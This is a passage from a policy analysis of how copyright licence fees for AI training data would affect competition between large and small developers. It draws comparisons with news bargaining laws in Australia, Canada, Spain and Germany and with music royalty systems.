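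The rules for exempting start-ups also have to cover whether training done for free stays exempt if the company grows or Google buys it. If the exemption expired retroactively, investors would face the same liability that worries them now. A levy on current revenue is easier to manage, because a company starts paying when its revenue passes the limit and owes nothing for earlier years. If a few developers earn most of the industry's revenue, rightsholders would also lose little by exempting the rest.

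## How licence fees compare with other costs

An exemption for small developers is worthwhile only if licence fees would otherwise hurt them. The Justice Department warns that only the largest companies might be able to afford the fees. Publishers reply that any likely fee is trivial compared with what developers already spend on computing.

### Licence prices and computing budgets

Known licence prices are small compared with the largest computing budgets. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A licence as large as News Corp's with OpenAI, at about $50 million a year, would cost Anthropic roughly one day of those expenses each year. The $1.5 billion Bartz settlement equals about a month of them.

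Other licences are mostly cheaper. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists deals in which Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 to $25 million a year, and OpenAI pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at least $16 million a year. The academic publisher Wiley reported a total of $23 million from several AI companies.

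OpenAI plans to spend even more on computing than Anthropic. In July 2026 it reportedly raised its projection for the period to 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a presentation from the same month gave about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, though that total may include other infrastructure. The $856 billion total averages about $171 billion a year, and at that rate OpenAI would spend the equivalent of News Corp's annual fee in less than three hours.

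In *Ziff Davis CEO* (2026), Vivek Shah uses this gap to answer the Justice Department. Shah runs Ziff Davis, an American digital publisher, and discloses that it is suing OpenAI. PPC Land's *Ziff Davis files major copyright lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the company wants at least hundreds of millions of dollars, so he has a direct interest in showing that OpenAI can pay. He argues that fees would be a "rounding error" for a company planning to spend $750 billion on computing. In his view, the cost of chips and energy is the barrier to competitors and the reason start-ups build on the leading models instead of training their own.

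The phrase "rounding error" fits today's contracts better than the sum Shah has in mind. He says the American music industry's royalties and licence payments come to just under $20 billion a year, and he imagines news publishers receiving a similar amount. That would be more than half of the $36 billion or so that OpenAI expects to earn in 2026, and about 12% of its average computing budget. If five developers split the cost equally, each would owe about $4 billion a year. OpenAI could probably pay that, but few smaller developers could.

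A large computing budget also doesn't mean a company has cash to spare. Stan reports that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, and that partners are financing much of the construction on top of that. Anthropic is better off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

Shah is right that the cost of computing already keeps most companies from training a leading model. For a new developer with $10 billion to spend on chips, a $50 million licence would add only 0.5% to that spending. The fee matters more to a company that spends less on training, perhaps because it wants a smaller model for one industry. Suppose such a company spends $5 million on training and $5 million on licences. If better methods cut the cost of training to $1 million, licences rise from half of its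 costs to five-sixths.

Computing costs for a given level of performance have been falling fast. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That estimate covers using a model rather than training one, but DeepSeek has shown that clever engineering can lower training costs too. Licence fees will not necessarily fall as computing costs do.

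### The same fee for two developers

Suppose an established developer earns $50 billion a year and a new one earns $20 million. Each trains one general-purpose model during the year.

| Terms | Established developer pays | New developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $200 million | $200 million (0.4% of revenue) | $200 million (ten times revenue) |
| $10 per million tokens, for ten trillion tokens | $100 million (0.2% of revenue) | $100 million (five times revenue) |
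| 2% of revenue | $1 billion | $400,000 |

In practice, a price per token is a flat fee, though it looks fairer because a developer pays only for the text it uses. The amount of text a model needs depends on how capable it is meant to be, not on how many people will pay to use it. If the two companies want comparable models, both will need about ten trillion tokens. The new developer owes its $100 million before it has sold anything, while the established one pays nothing extra when it signs up another million customers.

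If the new developer spent the same share of its revenue on licences as its competitor, it could buy only 4 billion tokens, 2,500 times fewer. That is far too few to train a general-purpose model. The developer could save money by reusing text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites research showing that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality. If the licence charged only once for each piece of text, the developer could buy 2.5 trillion tokens for $25 million and reuse them, but it would still owe more than a year's revenue.

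With a per-token price on grounding, by contrast, the charge rises with use, because a service fetches more text as it answers more questions. The charge therefore behaves more like a share of revenue.

Investors often cover a start-up's costs for years, so revenue is an imperfect measure of what it can afford. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* lists how much several independent developers had raised by March 2024. A $200 million fee would have taken 4% of Anthropic's $5 billion, 36% of Mistral's $553 million, 46% of Cohere's $435 million and 62% of AI21 Labs' $321 million. These start-ups were unusually well funded, and they also had to pay for chips and engineers.

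In this example, the 2% share would keep the new developer in business and bring rightsholders just over $1 billion, compared with $200 million if the flat fee drove the new developer out. One problem with the share is deciding what counts as AI revenue.

### What the training text would cost to write

Estimates of the cost of training data are much higher if developers have to pay for the labour behind it. Kandpal and Raffel, at the University of Toronto, studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They estimated the cost of replacing each dataset by hiring people to write the same amount of coherent text from scratch, rather than using market prices.

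The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. It also prices every word the same, whether it comes from a textbook or an advertisement. By this method, a 70,000-word novel costs $150 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* costs $85,560. The encyclopaedia's fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing.

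Kandpal and Raffel compared these sums with existing estimates of training costs, which cover hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. For most models, the text would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The multiple was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. They also compared data costs with annual revenue at ten developers. The data would have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight, and more than a full year's revenue at three.

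Their wage comes to about $2,140 per million words. Ten trillion tokens are roughly 7.5 trillion words, so at that rate the text that cost each developer $100 million in the earlier example would cost about $16 billion.

Developers are unlikely to be charged what it would cost to have their training text written again, because that cost is a poor guide to the price of a licence. Readers, advertisers and employers have already paid for much of the writing, and a publisher can license the same article to twenty developers. Real prices also have little to do with the number of words. Microsoft agreed to pay $5,000 for each HarperCollins title, more than thirty times Kandpal and Raffel's figure for a novel. If *The New York Times* produces 47 million tokens a year, as Sag's figures imply, a year's output would be worth about $75,000 by Kandpal and Raffel's method. Amazon pays the paper hundreds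 of times that, although its deal also covers the archive and summaries for its voice assistant.

The estimate shows that paying everyone upfront would be expensive even at very low rates. Kandpal and Raffel believe that developers should compensate writers, but they conclude that only the richest companies could afford to pay upfront, and they acknowledge the objection that compulsory payment might reinforce monopolies. They suggest royalties instead. The gap between large and small developers has widened since they wrote. Anthropic could now pay $16 billion from the cash it holds, while the new developer in the example would need 800 years of revenue to do so.

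### Training on text that is free to use

A developer that cannot afford licence fees could limit itself to text that is free to use. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources. They accepted works in the public domain and works whose owners allow anyone to use them for any purpose. The collection includes court opinions, patents, scientific papers, computer code, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

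To test the Common Pile, they trained two language models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Each has 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The first model beat others of the same size trained with the same amount of computing, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming and scientific knowledge but did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The second model was competitive with Llama 2.

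Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the Comma models show that a developer can build something useful from free text, but not that it can match a current leading model. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size, outperformed them on most tests. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the difference is partly due to a much larger budget and by itself is little evidence of the value of unlicensed text.

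More money for computing would not fully solve the problem, because the supply of free text is limited. Kandpal and colleagues trained the second Comma model by going through the first model's data about twice, repeating some sources up to 16 times. They think a better mixture of data would have improved the results, but they also want a larger collection.

Common Corpus, the other large free collection, is about the same size as the Common Pile but covers more languages and has much less English. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on several datasets. The model trained on the Common Pile beat the one trained on Common Corpus on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages that includes unlicensed text, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on scientific and scholarly knowledge. For a start-up making a research assistant,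 free text may be nearly good enough. A company that wants its model to write well about popular culture will miss more of the text that the free collections leave out.

Checking licences takes work as well. People often repost copyrighted material under licences they had no right to grant, and Kandpal and colleagues excluded several sources from their collection for this reason. They also criticise Common Corpus for not keeping full licence records for every document. A start-up that downloads either collection avoids most of this work but inherits any mistakes in it.

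### Synthetic data and open-weight models

Developers can supplement a small dataset with synthetic data. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* cites an MIT experiment in which a system trained only on AI-generated pictures did better than competing systems trained on the corresponding real ones. But synthetic data reproduce the gaps and biases of the data used to generate them. Relying heavily on them can lead to model collapse, in which a model's output gets worse as it trains on more machine-made material.

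It is also unclear whether synthetic data would escape a duty to pay. A model trained on unlicensed novels might generate the text that trains a second model. Kandpal and colleagues left machine-written text out of the Common Pile because nobody had established whether a developer can freely license it. If the law required payment only for training the first model, a start-up could train the second and get some of the value of the novels without paying for them. A large developer could do the same, and would have better models to generate the text.

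Many American companies avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Perplexity built its AI search engine on Meta's Llama. Adapting an existing model to a particular task takes a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset than training one from scratch, so a start-up might need a licence from one specialist publisher instead of hundreds.

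Abbott argues that open-weight models make data advantages much less durable. He cites figures showing that on some benchmarks the gap between the leading closed and open-weight models shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. The best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026, but many products don't need the very best model. Abbott's example is a tax assistant, which can succeed by being reliable at one job.

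Open-weight models help companies that sell AI products more than they help companies that want to train their own models. A start-up that builds on Llama depends on Meta to keep releasing new versions, and Meta's licence sets special conditions for products with more than 700 million users.

The form of a licence fee could affect how many open-weight models developers release. A developer would owe a flat or per-token fee in full even for a model it planned to give away, but under a revenue share it would owe little unless it made money from the model another way.

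Developers in countries that don't require payment could also train without paying for data and release their models to American companies. A fee only on training in the United States would then not apply to some of the most widely used models. A charge on the sale of AI services, like the levy Mensch wants for Europe, would apply to these models wherever they were trained, but it would also apply to start-ups that build on them.

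### Is data a barrier to entry?

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Satya Marar, his colleague at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, claim that access to data is "not currently a barrier to entry" in generative AI. They point out that by November 2024 seventeen organisations had built models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI, yet ChatGPT was the most popular chatbot. They also argue that data owners have good reason to sell to small developers as well as large ones.

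Their other main argument is that more data is not always better. They say a face-recognition system for a large American city will be more accurate if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race. Once a developer has enough of the right data, adding more brings smaller improvements, and a better algorithm or a more pleasant product may matter more. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company with the most data must win, but it applies less to a start-up that doesn't yet have enough.

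Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar treat the price of data as an ordinary capital cost. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a government remedy would. By that definition, a $200 million fee might not be a barrier even if it kept a start-up out, since investors could have paid it if they had thought the company was worth the money. The economist George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost that new companies must bear but established ones did not. Licence fees would fit his definition at first, because the leading developers trained their early models largely on text they had not paid for.

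Critics of large technology companies, including Radsch, think data matters much more. The IMF's *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025) argues that breaking up large platforms would not change the advantage of having the most data, and calls for wider access to data instead. It cites surveys that found at least 80% of the data collected worldwide goes unused. Abbott and Marar respond that companies would collect and organise less data if they had to share it with competitors.

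That dispute is mostly about data that outsiders cannot get, such as a search engine's records of what people click on. A start-up would not get those records by training on copyrighted books, whether for free or under an affordable licence. If such private data turns out to be decisive, licence fees matter less to competition than either side in the copyright debate suggests.

The history Abbott and Marar describe comes from a period when developers could copy most of their published training text for free. They list web scraping among the ways a new company can get data, and they cite GPT-3 and Grok as models trained entirely on material publicly available on the web. Their evidence shows that many companies could enter under those conditions, but not how many would have entered if they had needed licences.

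Much of their reasoning suggests that compulsory payment could do harm. They argue that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, increased the largest companies' market share because those companies could bear the cost of compliance more easily. In his own article, Abbott includes "licensing burdens" among the costs that large incumbents absorb far more easily than start-ups.

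## Who was paid under news bargaining laws

Lawmakers can spare start-ups the cost of a payment rule by applying it only to large companies, as Australia and Canada have done with news. They wrote their bargaining laws with Google and Meta in mind, and smaller platforms owe nothing. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether payment keeps new AI developers out, but they do show which publishers get the money. Spain and Germany instead gave publishers rights against news aggregators of every size, and small companies there did badly.

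### Australia's 2021 code

Australia's news bargaining code applies to a platform only once the Treasurer has designated it, and no platform has been designated, according to *News media bargaining code*, a page from ACMA, the country's media regulator. Google and Meta signed deals with publishers to avoid designation. A designated platform that made too low a final offer in arbitration could have had to pay whatever the publisher had asked.

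Meta, then called Facebook, blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, while Parliament was considering the code. It restored the news after the government agreed to amendments, one of which requires the Treasurer to consider the deals a platform has already made before designating it under the code. A platform could therefore stay outside the code by signing enough deals with publishers of its choice.

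The journalists' union told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the code had produced 30 agreements worth more than A$200 million. Caroline Fisher and Sora Park of the University of Canberra, in *New laws to make tech companies pay for news will help* (2026), put the income at A$200 million to A$250 million a year.

Most of the money seems to have gone to established companies. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3*, the committee report's chapter on the code, records this as witnesses' main criticism. Some thought the code had left new and small publishers worse off because only their larger competitors gained extra income.

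The contracts are confidential, so no official figures show how the platforms divided the money. Scott Purcell of the independent publisher Man of Many estimates in *The Same Regulator That Counts 2,864 Australian News Outlets* (2026) that 60 to 70 percent went to News Corp Australia, Nine Entertainment and Seven West Media. He gives no source for the estimate, and his company received nothing. He says Google told Man of Many that its work was "not core news", although the regulator had registered the company as a news business at the time.

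Rod Sims, who led the competition authority when it designed the code, thinks the code worked very well. He wrote in The Guardian that Google and Meta had signed deals with virtually all publishers, large and small, and had paid about A$1 billion in total. Sims and Purcell could both be mostly right, because nearly every publisher could have had a deal while three of them received most of the money.

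Andrew Schreyer of Country Press Australia, which represents regional papers, told the committee that the papers with agreements "would not be around" without the payments, though he could not reveal the amounts. The ABC, the public broadcaster, said its deals had paid for 60 more journalists and a presence in ten new places. The code may have widened the gap between large and small publishers while still saving some of the smallest, because a sum that would make little difference to News Corp can keep a country weekly open.

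How most publishers spent the money is unknown because the code did not require them to report it. Purcell points out that the three companies he names as the main recipients made about 450 journalists redundant in 2024. They might have cut more jobs without the payments, but the cuts show that paying a publisher does not guarantee that its reporters will keep their jobs.

### Meta's exit

In February 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. It told the committee that news links make up less than three percent of what most people see in their Facebook feeds, and that users move on to other content when news disappears. News Corp's Australian head replied that 48 percent of Australians get news through a Meta platform. These figures measure different things. Someone who sees two news links among a hundred posts counts towards the 48 percent, even though news is two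 percent of that person's feed.

Publishers' bargaining power depends on how much a platform would lose without news. Private Media, another independent publisher, told the committee that Google was renewing its deals because a search engine needs news to work properly, whereas Meta did not need news. The government could still have designated Meta under the code. Many witnesses wanted it to, but they also feared that Meta would respond by removing news, as it had done in Canada. The code applies only to platforms that carry news, so Meta would then have owed nothing.

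### A charge on platforms that leave

In August 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, which charges platforms 2.75% of their advertising revenue whether or not they carry news. Some reports give a lower rate because it rose as the bill progressed. It was 2.25% in the April draft, 2.5% in early August and 2.75% in the version that passed (Fahey, 2026, *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*). The Australian Taxation Office says the law took effect on 27 August and applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

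Only very large services owe the charge. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a social media service must have more than 5 million monthly users in Australia, or a search service more than 10 million, and its owner must earn more than A$250 million from digital advertising there. A statement by opposition senator Sarah Henderson, *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, names Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn as the companies that will have to contribute.

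A platform can reduce the charge by signing deals with at least eight news companies. Every dollar it pays a publisher takes A$1.50 off the charge, or A$2 if the publisher's turnover is below about A$50 million. The government set the higher rate because small publishers have less bargaining power and are less likely to get deals, according to PPC Land's *Australia's news tax on Google and Meta*. A platform that owes A$100 million could cancel the charge by paying large publishers about A$67 million or small ones A$50 million.

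The law also limits how much of the charge a platform can cancel through deals with any one publisher. In early August the government lowered this limit from 25% to about 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the companies with the most journalists, and the government restored the 25% limit, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026). At the same time, the government raised the minimum number of deals from six to eight.

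Country Press Australia welcomed the higher minimum, but the two changes together may have helped the largest publishers more. With a 17% limit, a platform had to pay substantial sums to six publishers to cancel the whole charge. With a 25% limit, it can cancel nearly all of the charge by paying four. Fisher and Park note that four companies could take 99% of the money while four others share the remaining 1%. On a charge of A$100 million, a platform could pay four large publishers A$16.5 million each and four small ones A$125,000 each, and owe nothing more.

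Platforms may not sign any deals, even though deals are cheaper than the charge. Purcell understands that Google plans to pay the charge. He thinks the platforms care more about avoiding a global precedent of negotiating with individual publishers than about halving their bill in a mid-sized country. If they sign no deals, the larger offset for small publishers would have no effect, and the government's rules for dividing the charge would determine who gets paid.

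The law leaves out most AI services. JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a service is excluded if it solely or primarily uses large language models. A search engine that adds AI summaries to its results is still covered. Purcell adds that the charge falls on digital advertising, from which AI assistants earn little. So Google must pay or sign deals when it sells advertising around an AI summary of the news, while OpenAI owes nothing when ChatGPT summarises the same news. Fisher and Park call the exclusion a missed opportunity, but it favours AI developers competing with Google, several of which are now very large themselves.

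### Splitting the charge by headcount

Any charge that platforms pay goes into a fund for publishers. In an analysis for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Julie Eisenberg explains how the government will divide it. The news agency Australian Associated Press gets 5%, and another 5% goes to grants for organisations with revenue under A$150,000. Registered publishers share the remaining 90% according to how many editorial staff they employ. Each editorial worker counts as 1.2 workers if the employer has revenue below A$50 million, is regional or serves a diverse community.

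The weighting has only a small effect on the totals. If A$90 million were split between one large publisher with 900 editorial workers and ten small ones with ten workers each, the large publisher would get 90% of the money without the weighting. With it, each small publisher would count as having 12 workers, and the large publisher would still get 88%, or A$79.4 million, while each small one would get about A$1.06 million.

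Per worker, however, the large publisher gets about A$88,000 and each small one about A$106,000. Under the headcount formula, a large publisher gets more money only because it employs more people, so it loses any extra it could have gained from bargaining power in a private deal.

Publishers disagreed sharply about the formula. Eisenberg reviewed 46 submissions to the government in an earlier piece for UTS. Guardian Australia argued that paying by headcount rewards size over productivity. Smaller digital publishers said the formula suited old media companies and left out newer ones that rely on freelancers. The final law counts freelancers and some volunteers at very small publishers. Many submitters also argued that a publisher with its own platform deals should not get a share of the fund, but the law does not prevent this. Eisenberg expects larger companies to benefit whether the platforms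 sign deals, pay the charge or do both.

Purcell's main complaint is that most of the industry cannot get into the scheme. He compares the fewer than 100 companies on the register kept by the regulator, ACMA, with the 2,864 professional news outlets it counted in 2024 (ACMA, 2025). Updated figures in ACMA's *Indicator 3 news outlets* (2026) imply a total of about 2,700. But this compares companies with outlets, and one company can own dozens of outlets. ACMA's *Register of eligible news businesses* listed about 100 active companies in November 2026, with several hundred news sources among them. The multilingual broadcaster SBS had registered 63 language services, and a company called SA Today had registered 25 newspapers. The count of outlets also includes 454 community radio stations, about a sixth of the total.

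A company needs revenue of more than A$150,000 to register, which excludes some small publishers. Fisher and Park report that 35% of the roughly 200 members of the Local and Independent News Association earn less than that. Publishers below the threshold can apply only for the grants, which make up 5% of the fund.

The prospect of money has also led publishers to register. Fifteen companies joined between 27 August, when the law took effect, and 5 November, including the ABC, the television company Network Ten and a small rural newspaper, the *Condobolin Argus*. Man of Many rejoined on 11 September, eight months after the regulator removed it because too little of its work counted as core news. Purcell says that what it published had not changed between its first registration and its removal. If a fund for AI training inputs paid only for certain kinds of work, a small publisher's income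 could likewise depend on how an official interpreted the definition.

### Canada

Canada's Online News Act also threatened platforms with compulsory bargaining. Meta responded in August 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026) reports that Google paid C$102.5 million in 2026.

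The Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit, divides Google's money mainly by the number of journalists each company employs, within a fixed share for each type of outlet. The shares are 7% for the CBC (the public broadcaster), 30% for other broadcasters and 63% for publishers, according to Cultural Policy Hub's *Supporting Canadian local journalism* (2025). *Postmedia Piggies Are Hogging The Funding Trough* (Mastracci, 2026) adds up what some recipients got over the first two years.

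| Recipient | Type | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Postmedia | Newspaper chain | C$16.9 million |
| Bell Media | Broadcaster | C$16.8 million |
| CBC | Public broadcaster | C$13.8 million |
| Corus Entertainment | Broadcaster | C$10.9 million |
| *The Globe and Mail* | National newspaper | C$7.7 million |
| The Narwhal | Independent website | C$540,000 |
| The Tyee | Independent website | C$491,000 |
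| Canadaland | Independent website and podcasts | C$432,000 |

The five largest recipients took C$66.1 million, about a third of what Google paid. By Purcell's estimate, three companies in Australia took about twice that share. The comparison is rough because the estimate is uncertain and the two countries' media industries differ. Still, the difference is what one would expect if private bargaining favours large owners more than a public formula does.

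The fixed shares also limit how much the largest newsrooms receive. The CBC received close to 7% of two years' payments, so it would probably have received more without the limit, and other outlets less. The shares do less to limit large companies within each group. Bell and Corus together received C$27.7 million, nearly half of what was available to broadcasters other than the CBC.

The money reached many small outlets, but some received very little. Legree reports that 445 organisations received payments in the first year. According to J-Source, Postmedia had already received C$4.2 million when the collective published its first list of recipients in 2025, while Peterborough Currents, a local news site in Ontario, had received about C$5,000.

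Mastracci writes for The Maple, which chose not to apply for the money, and he objects most to Postmedia's share. He cites a media union's statement that an American hedge fund owns about 63% of the chain and that tens of millions of dollars a year leave Canada for its American owners. A headcount formula rewards a company for employing journalists, but the company can still use the payment to replace money it would have spent on them anyway.

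Dividing money by headcount costs little to administer only if applicants report their staff numbers honestly. The collective paid out about C$60 million in March 2025 before checking those numbers in detail, because it wanted to distribute the money quickly. An auditor later found that some companies had overstated their numbers or could not document them. The collective told Legree that less than 0.1% of the first year's money had proved unrecoverable. Payroll records made these mistakes fairly easy to find and correct.

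When Meta blocked news in Canada, outlets lost engagement as well as a possible payment. In *Old News, New Reality* (2024), the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that a year after the ban, Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. About 212 local outlets, or 30% of those that had been active on social media, had stopped posting there. Small local sites may have relied on Facebook to find readers more than national newspapers, which have subscribers who visit their websites directly. Meta appears to have lost little. Reuters reported in August 2023 that data from two tracking companies showed almost no change in Canadians' use of Facebook after the ban began.

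It is harder to tell whether the Act has helped local news overall, because some outlets gained money from Google but lost readers from Facebook. In its *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025*, the CRTC considered it too early for a full analysis. The government may change its policy before one is done. Geist (2026) writes in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that Canada's 2026 budget largely abandons the strategy of making platforms pay and replaces it with about C$1.5 billion of public support for culture and news. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) describes reports that Ottawa was close to a deal with Meta to bring news back to Facebook and Instagram.

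### Spain and Germany

Spain passed a law in 2014 that required news aggregators to pay for showing short extracts from articles. Publishers could not waive the fee, so a small newspaper that wanted readers from Google could not offer its extracts for free. Google closed its Spanish news service in December 2014, shortly before the law took effect, and reopened it in 2022.

*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), by Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál, measures how the closure of Google News affected publishers by comparing its former users with similar people who had not used it. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news, and their visits to publishers' own pages fell by about 10%. Small publishers suffered nearly all of this loss, while large publishers' total traffic did not change significantly. People who can no longer find articles through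 an aggregator tend to go straight to newspapers they already know.

Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil reached a similar result in *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020). Daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14%, and outlets with fewer visitors lost more. Spain's law gave every publisher the same right to payment, but none received any from Google News.

Germany's law, which took effect in 2013, gave publishers a right that they could waive. A collecting society called VG Media demanded payment on behalf of many publishers, including Axel Springer, the owner of *Bild*. In October 2014 Google announced that it would stop showing extracts and pictures from the society's members unless they let it use them for free. Most agreed. Axel Springer refused for some of its titles, then agreed two weeks later after reporting that traffic to them had fallen by almost 40% from Google's search results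 and almost 80% from Google News.

VG Media did not offer smaller search services the same free licence, so T-Online and 1&1 dropped the publishers it represented from their results. The dominant search engine could therefore use the publishers' content for free, while its much smaller competitors had to pay for it or do without. This lasted until 2019, when the EU's highest court ruled that Germany could not enforce the law because it had not notified the European Commission beforehand.

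Of the four countries, Germany gives the clearest evidence that a right to payment can protect a dominant company. The largest company there avoided the fees because publishers needed its traffic. The Justice Department describes a different advantage in AI, arguing that only the largest companies could afford the fees.

### News links and AI models

Publishers gave in to Google because refusing would have lost them readers. Training sends publishers no readers, so a publisher that refuses to license its archive for training loses only the fee. Grounding is closer to the German case, because an AI answer can include links and Google shows its AI answers alongside ordinary search results. A newspaper that gets much of its traffic from Google may accept little or no payment from it but still charge a start-up that sends no visitors. A law giving publishers a right to payment for grounding could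 therefore burden the start-up more than Google, even if it applied to both.

A platform can also stop using news more easily than an AI developer can. Meta removed news from Facebook in Canada within weeks. A developer can stop fetching articles for grounding just as quickly, but a model already trained on them retains their influence. Removing that influence is unreliable, and training a new model without the articles is expensive. A law that charged for past training would therefore be harder to escape than Canada's. Developers could more easily avoid a charge on future training by leaving a country's newspapers out of their next models.

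Whether an AI developer would pay for news depends on how much its model needs it. The Australian journalists' union argued before a parliamentary committee that Meta trains AI on news, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that it has little use for news. Researchers at an Australian university centre told the same committee that Google and OpenAI value news more than Meta does. But in a country with few readers, whose language is widely spoken elsewhere, a developer could probably replace local reporting with foreign news for most purposes. Small publishers that cover local councils would then have the weakest bargaining position.

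Companies cannot avoid Australia's 2026 charge by withdrawing news, because it applies to their revenue whether or not they use news. The levies proposed for AI services would work in much the same way. Under the Australian charge's thresholds, a new search engine could grow to 10 million Australian users without owing anything. No small company has had to pay under Australia's or Canada's law, so there is no evidence from either country of how a fee on every developer would affect a start-up.

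Dividing the money by headcount would be harder to copy for AI training data. Officials can check the payrolls of newspapers and broadcasters, but most of the people whose work trains AI models, including novelists, photographers, programmers and forum users, do not work in newsrooms. A fund that paid by headcount would give them nothing, while a photo agency or a publishing house could claim for its whole staff.

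## What music royalties did to small firms and small authors

Broadcasters, bars and concert halls have paid songwriters in bulk through collecting societies for more than a century. Unlike the news laws, music licensing has charged very small companies and has had to divide the money among large numbers of individual authors.

### From blanket licence to payout

The American society ASCAP began in 1914 because composers could not track every restaurant that played their songs, and restaurants had no practical way to ask each composer for permission. ASCAP's blanket licence solved both problems, as Anu Sawkar of the Federal Trade Commission explains in Columbia Law School's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024).

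A songwriter joins a society and lets it license her songs. The society charges each user under a tariff, which may depend on the size of a bar or the revenue of a broadcaster. Radio stations and streaming services report what they played, and the society matches those reports to its register of songs. It then deducts its costs and pays the writers and publishers. Stim, Sweden's society, reports that it took in SEK 3.1 billion in 2025 and paid out SEK 2.7 billion. Overhead accounts for only part of the difference, because societies often pay out money the year after they collect it.

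Small authors can lose money when royalty societies have poor data on whose music is played. Few bars record what they play, so American societies have largely divided the fees from bars according to what is popular on radio and television. A songwriter whose band plays in bars every week but never gets on the radio could receive nothing from those fees. ASCAP and its competitor BMI now partly correct this by letting performers report their own concerts.

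### Why ASCAP and BMI must license everyone

A single song usually has substitutes, so its owner has little power over the price. A blanket licence removes the competition between songs, because one fee covers them all. In 1932 ASCAP charged radio stations 5% of their advertising revenue, and it later demanded 15%. The stations then boycotted ASCAP's music. They could do this because they had founded their own supplier, BMI, in 1939, which a start-up could hardly have done, and could play its songs and music that was out of copyright.

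The Justice Department sued the music licensing societies ASCAP and BMI in 1941, arguing that they were fixing prices. It settled the cases through consent decrees, which are court-enforced agreements. The decrees require both societies to license anyone who asks and to charge similar customers the same rate. Their members can still license songs directly. If a society and a customer cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge sets one, and the customer can play the music in the meantime.

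A similar duty would have prevented Thomson Reuters from refusing to license its headnotes to ROSS. But the decrees protect access better than they protect small customers from high prices. A rate case is expensive, and an equal rate can still be too high for a new company. The decrees also don't bind two smaller American societies, SESAC and Global Music Rights. A streaming service generally needs licences from all four societies, because listeners expect to find every song. Sawkar says many customers can no longer replace one society with another, the way radio stations once could by switching to BMI.

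Music publishers asked the Justice Department to let them withdraw streaming rights from the societies, hoping to negotiate higher prices directly. According to Columbia Law School's transcript, the department began reviewing the decrees in 2014 and again in 2019, and left them unchanged both times.

### The price of internet radio

ASCAP and BMI license compositions. The recording of a song has a separate copyright, which a record label usually owns. Since 1998 American internet radio stations have been able to play recordings under a statutory licence, and SoundExchange collects the fees. If the labels and the stations do not agree on a rate, the government sets one.

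In June 2002 the Librarian of Congress set the commercial royalty rate at 0.07 cents each time one listener heard one song, and backdated it to October 1998. At that rate, a station playing 15 songs an hour to an average of 100 listeners, day and night, would have owed about $9,200 a year for about 13 million performances. A hobbyist who earned $5,000 a year from advertising could not have paid this out of revenue, and some stations, including SomaFM in San Francisco, stopped streaming.

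Congress passed the Small Webcaster Settlement Act later that year. It allowed SoundExchange to let small stations choose to pay a share of their revenue instead, or a share of their expenses if that was more, and SomaFM returned. The option lasted, with changes, until the end of 2015.

| Government decision | Standard rate per song per listener | Option for small commercial stations |
|---|---|---|
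| 2002 | 0.07 cents | 8 to 12% of revenue |
| 2007 | 0.08 cents for 2006, rising to 0.19 cents for 2010 | 10 to 14% of revenue |
| 2015 | 0.17 cents for 2016, for services free to listeners | None |

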